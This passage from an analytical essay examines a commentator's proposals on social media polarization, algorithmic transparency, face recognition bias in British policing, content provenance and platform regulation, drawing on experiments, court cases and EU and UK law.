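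Agents in this model never drop a neighbor, whereas real users often unfollow people. *How social media echo chambers emerge* (Blex, 2020) describes a model Blex built with Taha Yasseri, in which people choose their connections. The network starts perfectly mixed, with half of all connections running between two political camps. Everyone prefers to have more connections within their own camp, and over time the network splits into two groups with no contact between them. Blex and Yasseri then added an algorithm that forcibly replaces connections within a camp with connections across camps. To keep the network mixed in the long run, the algorithm would have to replace more connections than exist.

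Blex calls the model highly abstract and does not claim that real networks will split completely. But the model reveals a weakness in Smith's advice, since people who unblock their opponents can block them again. Blex also points out that a connection matters only if people give some credence to the person at the other end, so a relative they consider crazy rarely changes their politics.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, give a different reason for doubt. Their simulated agents were designed to seek only accuracy but still polarized, partly because of how they judged which sources to trust. Polarization was worse in larger networks. So removing confirmation bias would not necessarily remove polarization, and enlarging a network would not necessarily improve it.

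### Experiments with real feeds

Most experiments measure affective polarization, which is hostility toward the opposing party. Researchers typically ask people to rate both parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 and take the gap between the two ratings. Affective polarization is closer to Smith's concern than the model's measure, because people can disagree without disliking each other.

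Simply showing people opposing views can backfire. In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018), Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from the other side's politicians and commentators. Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats became slightly more liberal, though the change among Democrats was not statistically significant. But in a 2021 study, the economist Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets they would normally disagree with, and the gap between their ratings of the two parties shrank by about one point.

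Meta worked with academics on a set of large experiments during the 2020 US election. In one, Nyhan and colleagues studied 23,377 Facebook users and cut the posts that some of them saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This is close to what Smith asks for, but it had no measurable effect on affective polarization. Other experiments removed reshared posts or replaced the personalized feed with a chronological one, and did not reduce polarization either.

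Feed algorithms can still influence political views. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Neither feed changed affective polarization, but people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on policy and current events, by about 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. A less personalized feed might therefore prevent such effects in new users without reversing them in existing ones.

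Changing the kind of posts people see has worked somewhat better. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds for a week. Moving them down narrowed the thermometer gap by about 2.1 points.

Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). They assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the alternatives made participants feel warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. This narrowed the gap by 1.5 points, about as much as it had been growing every two and a half years. Empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence did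 not change significantly.

| Alternative feed | What it did | Statistically significant fall in polarization? |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning | No |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults and moral outrage | Yes, 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | No |
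| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | No |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | Yes, 0.044 standard deviations |

Add News comes closest to Smith's public-service feed, although it still personalized the feed by matching stories to each user's interests. Its success is good evidence for his proposal, but it did not make people better informed, and they reported worse experiences on the platforms. "News that you don't usually want" may be good for people even if they don't want it. Diverse Approval, which gave both parties posts they could both like, is closer to mixing. Its estimated effect was also a reduction, but too small to distinguish from chance.

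The platforms lost little user time. Across the five alternatives, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

Another approach is to reduce the reach of the most amplified accounts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes an eight-week trial that William Brady and colleagues ran around the same election with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller network. Some users got a feed that promoted whatever drew the most engagement. Others got one that limited the reach of the accounts such feeds usually amplify, without selecting for a range of political views. The second group saw fewer toxic and political posts and enjoyed the platform more. The first group overestimated how much others in their network disliked the opposing party. In the terms of Smith's model, the second feed limits how far biased agents can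 spread their signals.

In all of these trials, the participants' friends kept using the platforms as usual, whereas Smith's argument is about what happens when the whole network opens up. Only the platforms can test a ranking change for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect that such a change would have larger effects, because less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists would adapt what they write.

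## Transparency, trusted sources and regulation

Smith wants people to be able to question algorithms and to trace what they see online to sources they can trust. Researchers who want to study a platform's feed and suspects who want to challenge a face match depend on what companies choose to reveal.

Some of Smith's thinking here goes back to a holiday picture that Google's photo software sent him. In PetaPixel's *It’s Official* (2014), he describes the picture, which shows him and his wife smiling together in a Normandy bistro. The software had combined two photos, and Smith wrote that "this moment never happened." When he retold the story in The Big Issue five years later, he was also worried about police cameras and fake videos.

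### Questioning an algorithm

In that article Smith argues that algorithms are too complex to question as one could an eyewitness. Louise Amoore, a professor at Durham University, had made nearly the same point to members of Parliament. She told them that a court can ask a witness "How did you arrive at that judgment?" but can't ask a machine learning algorithm, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018).

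People who call for transparency in response may want quite different things:

- Publishing the code lets experts inspect the procedure.
- Explaining a decision tells one person why it went the way it did.
- Auditing outcomes means running the software on many known cases and counting its mistakes, group by group.
- Tracing provenance means recording where a piece of content came from and how it was altered.

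Smith's comparison most directly supports requiring explanations, because a lawyer questions a witness about one particular sighting. Publishing code would help much less. The data scientist Janet Bastiman told the committee that most people could not challenge a machine learning system even if they had its full structure and training data. Publication also helps people who want to cheat the system. After Google described how its early search algorithm ranked pages by the links to them, spammers paid each other for links.

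A list of the features a program uses is easier to understand than its code, and it shows which facts the program reduces people to. Police in Durham used a program called HART to help decide which suspects could avoid prosecution. HART used 34 predictors, including age, gender and postcode. The police dropped a postcode field after a review raised concerns that it might count against people from poorer areas.

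Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the committee about counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change in an applicant's details that would have changed the decision. A rejected borrower might learn that the lender would have approved the loan if their income had been £15,000 higher, and could then check whether the lender had recorded their income correctly. These explanations do not require anyone to inspect the program's inner workings.

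This kind of explanation works badly for modern face recognition, which turns each face into a long list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. A suspect gains nothing from hearing that they would not have matched if the 87th number had been lower.

An audit is more useful here because an auditor can show the software 10,000 faces and count its errors. Lawyers question eyewitnesses to find out how far to trust them, but no court can run that test on a witness, so in this respect an algorithm is easier to test than a person. However, the audit gives only an average error rate. To contest one match, the suspect also needs to see the original image, know where it came from, and have someone with authority listen to other evidence.

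England's 2020 school exam results showed what happens without that last step. The pandemic had closed exam halls, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that adjusted teachers' predicted grades, partly according to how earlier pupils at the same school had done. Judging pupils by their predecessors' results is prejudice in Smith's sense. Ofqual published more than 300 pages on the method, but a strong pupil at a weak school could not use them to get a better grade. After protests, the government withdrew the results within days. In its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision making*, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body, wrote that society may reasonably conclude that justice requires room for human judgment to intervene.

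### Face recognition and the police

British police use face recognition in two ways. Live systems compare passers-by with a watchlist, while retrospective systems compare a stored image, such as a frame from a shop's camera, with custody photos.

In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's audit of the retrospective software. The laboratory searched for people who were not in the database and counted how often the software offered a match anyway. At one setting it did so in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. The Home Office said it had bought replacement software.

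Police can reduce such errors by requiring closer matches. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that police chiefs did this after learning of the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. In The Big Issue, Smith had warned that a justice system under pressure to be efficient might unconsciously steer its algorithms toward pictures that help win convictions. The police chiefs acted knowingly and wanted leads rather than convictions, but they had the incentive Smith described.

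The live systems do better. The laboratory reported in 2023 that the software used in London and South Wales showed no significant difference between ethnic groups at the recommended setting, though it did at looser settings. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and counted ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. Even if 40% of the people passing the cameras were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts out of ten only about 1% of the time. The software may not be the whole cause, because a watchlist with many Black faces gives a Black passer-by more chances to match.

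The Home Office told the committee that officers must confirm each match and do not arrest people on the basis of a software match alone. But these checks can offer little protection. In 2024, officers in London stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works to prevent knife crime, after a false match. They kept questioning him even though he showed them identification, and gave the match more weight than his answers.

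British police adopted face recognition without a statute written for it, relying on their general powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. Officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that the police still had to check for bias, a requirement close to an audit. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework.

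### The parliamentary inquiry

Smith made a small contribution to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry. He says in a blog post that he "put some comments in" to evidence from UCL, along with many other UCL authors. The inquiry opened in February 2017, stopped for that year's general election and resumed in September, although his contribution is sometimes dated to 2015. The committee lists one UCL submission from before the election and one from after it. Smith's post appears among others from early 2017, so his comments probably went into the earlier submission. UCL submitted both in its own name, so neither can be read as a statement of his personal views.

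The earlier submission warned that releasing a trained model might expose private data about the people in its training set. UCL also wanted a stronger right to an explanation, covering "semi-automated" decisions as well as fully automated ones. This matters for Smith's proposal to leave decisions to people, because a company could avoid a law that covers only fully automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends.

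The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee shared this concern about rubber-stamping. Its main recommendations in May 2018 were that the government should publish a list of the significant algorithms it uses and, by default, explanations of any that affect people's rights and liberties. It asked the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to assess audits, certification and ethics boards, and to consider how people could challenge decisions. Witnesses disagreed about whether algorithms needed their own regulator. The committee preferred to extend the work of existing regulators, such as those for finance and health.

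The results were modest. The government never gave the Centre the legal independence it had planned, and renamed it in 2024. The government did create a public register of algorithms and required central departments to use it, but the Commons Public Accounts Committee found that it had only 33 entries in January 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 partly addresses the worry about rubber-stamping by treating a decision as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved.

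### Trusting the source

Smith wrote of fake images in The Big Issue, "Ironically, human trust may be the only solution." He expected new tools to trace the sources of images and video. Any source could still mislead, so he wanted the public to be able to rely on institutions with regulated standards, such as those of journalism.

The tools now exist, and the best known is Content Credentials, a standard from a coalition whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera computes a short code, called a hash, from the image and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and changing a single pixel changes the hash. Editing software can add signed entries, so a record attached to Smith's bistro photo could have shown that a program had combined two pictures.

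Phone makers have increased both the need for such records and their use. The BBC's *Google Pixel's face-altering photo tool sparks AI manipulation debate* describes how Google's Pixel 8 phones use AI to help alter people's expressions, much as the software had altered Smith's wife's. In 2025, with the Pixel 10, Google began attaching Content Credentials to the photos its phones take.

However, the records often do not reach viewers. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users that it was artificial. Signatures can also be wrong. In September 2025 a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon revoked its certificates.

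Even a perfect provenance record shows only who signed a picture and what they did to it, so a real photo of a flood with a false caption would pass every check. Feng and colleagues (2023) showed such records to 595 social media users and found that they helped people doubt deceptive content, but that incomplete records also made people doubt honest content. This supports Smith's view that tracing a source is not enough and that people must also have reason to trust it.

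It is less clear who should set the standards. Ofcom, a regulator created by law, requires British broadcasters to be duly impartial. Most British national newspapers answer to IPSO, which the industry funds, while The Guardian and the Financial Times handle complaints themselves. American newspapers have no regulator. Smith does not choose between these arrangements, although he warns in the same article against "a common, centrally dictated perspective". Standards for procedure, such as correcting errors and disclosing owners, are less likely to impose such a perspective than standards for what counts as true.

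Polarized countries lack trust. In 2025 Gallup found that 51% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans trusted the American mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. A label showing that a video came from a major newspaper would reassure many Democrats and put off many Republicans. Smith told The Purple Principle that societies work by trusting people who have had time to learn what others haven't, and that algorithmic media have weakened this trust. If he is right, his remedy depends on trust that has already been weakened. Provenance records can still help people recognize impostors of sources they already trust.

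### Are platforms media companies?

Smith told the podcast that Facebook, Twitter (now X) and "to some extent Google" are media companies and need media regulation. He argued that it doesn't matter that the content comes from many different people, because the companies send it to many people, who absorb "what is effectively broadcast content". He did not say which rules should apply.

Smith pointed out that algorithms arrange Facebook's feed, doing the job of an editor. This is a better reason than reach alone, because the postal service also delivers other people's words to millions, but Facebook decides which posts a user sees first. Smith overstated how much people relied on that feed when he said he believed half of Americans got their news entirely from Facebook during the 2016 election. The Pew Research Center found that year that 44% of American adults got at least some news there.

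Smith also said in the interview that the internet "isn't broadcasting; it's narrowcasting". This makes broadcasting rules hard to apply. A regulator can watch a television channel and judge whether it is balanced, but each Facebook user sees a different feed. The regulator would have to examine the ranking system or a large sample of feeds, so this kind of regulation depends on the audits discussed above.

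American law draws the line between hosting and publishing in almost the opposite place from Smith. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), courts may not treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Without this protection, a platform could be sued over any of billions of posts and would probably delete anything risky. Smith's argument is stronger if it applies only to how a platform chooses and promotes posts. A law could regulate how a platform decides to promote a user's false post without making it liable for the falsehood.

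### The Fairness Doctrine

Smith mentions the Fairness Doctrine as a precedent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set it out in 1949, requiring licensed radio and television stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. It did not require balance within every program or objectivity, although Smith implied the first and the podcast's host suggested the second. Congress passed a bill in 1987 to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it, and the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine later that year.

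Smith told The Purple Principle, "I defy anyone to say that the outcome has been positive." The FCC had argued that the Fairness Doctrine defeated its own purpose, because a station that avoided controversy also avoided complaints and demands for airtime. Talk radio grew quickly after 1987, which fits that argument, although cheaper satellite distribution also helped. Governments also abused the doctrine. Under President Kennedy, Democrats organized complaints against hostile right-wing stations.

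The growth of one-sided talk radio also gives Smith some support, but there is little evidence that repeal caused America's polarization. The doctrine applied to broadcasters, so it would probably not have restrained Fox News or MSNBC, the cable channels in Smith's example, which both started in 1996. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2022) compared hostility between parties in 12 countries over four decades and found that it rose fastest in the United States and fell in Britain, which kept its impartiality rules for broadcasters throughout. This is consistent with Smith's view, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence. The British case does show that broadcasters can cover controversial subjects under a duty of impartiality.

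Free speech protection is the hardest obstacle in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969 because there were too few radio frequencies for everyone who wanted one. Five years later it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. Websites don't depend on scarce frequencies, so platforms resemble newspapers more than broadcasters. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court's majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts under its own content rules.

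Calling Facebook a media company may therefore make it harder to regulate in America, because it would strengthen the company's claim to an editor's rights. The Court left open whether those rights cover a feed that responds only to users' behavior. Smith's remark that Facebook has algorithms where a newspaper has an editor might help his case on that question, since a program that only follows clicks may not express anyone's opinion.

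### What European and British law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to Smith's request for a less personalized feed. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Users have to choose this version, and a chronological feed from accounts they already follow would qualify, so the law does not guarantee variety or mixing. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop its apps from switching users back to the profiled feed who had opted out of it.

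The Act covers more of what Smith wants on transparency. Platforms must disclose the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest must pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access and for selling blue check marks that users could mistake for proof of identity. The check marks were a false signal about sources that no technical standard for provenance would have prevented.

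The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, including those that score borrowers, to design them so that a person can understand their limits and override them. People significantly affected by a decision made using such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as credit and policing. The duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since August 2026. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, which would rule out a modern version of Lombroso's methods. It also bans most live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks.

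Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) regulates platforms mainly to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom enforces it and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Smith wanted governments to treat platforms as media companies, and in Britain they now share a regulator with the broadcasters. But Ofcom can't require Facebook to be impartial as it requires the BBC to be, and the Act gives adults no right to a less personalized feed. The Act also calls for the largest platforms to let adults filter out everyone who has not verified their identity, which runs against Smith's advice to unblock people.
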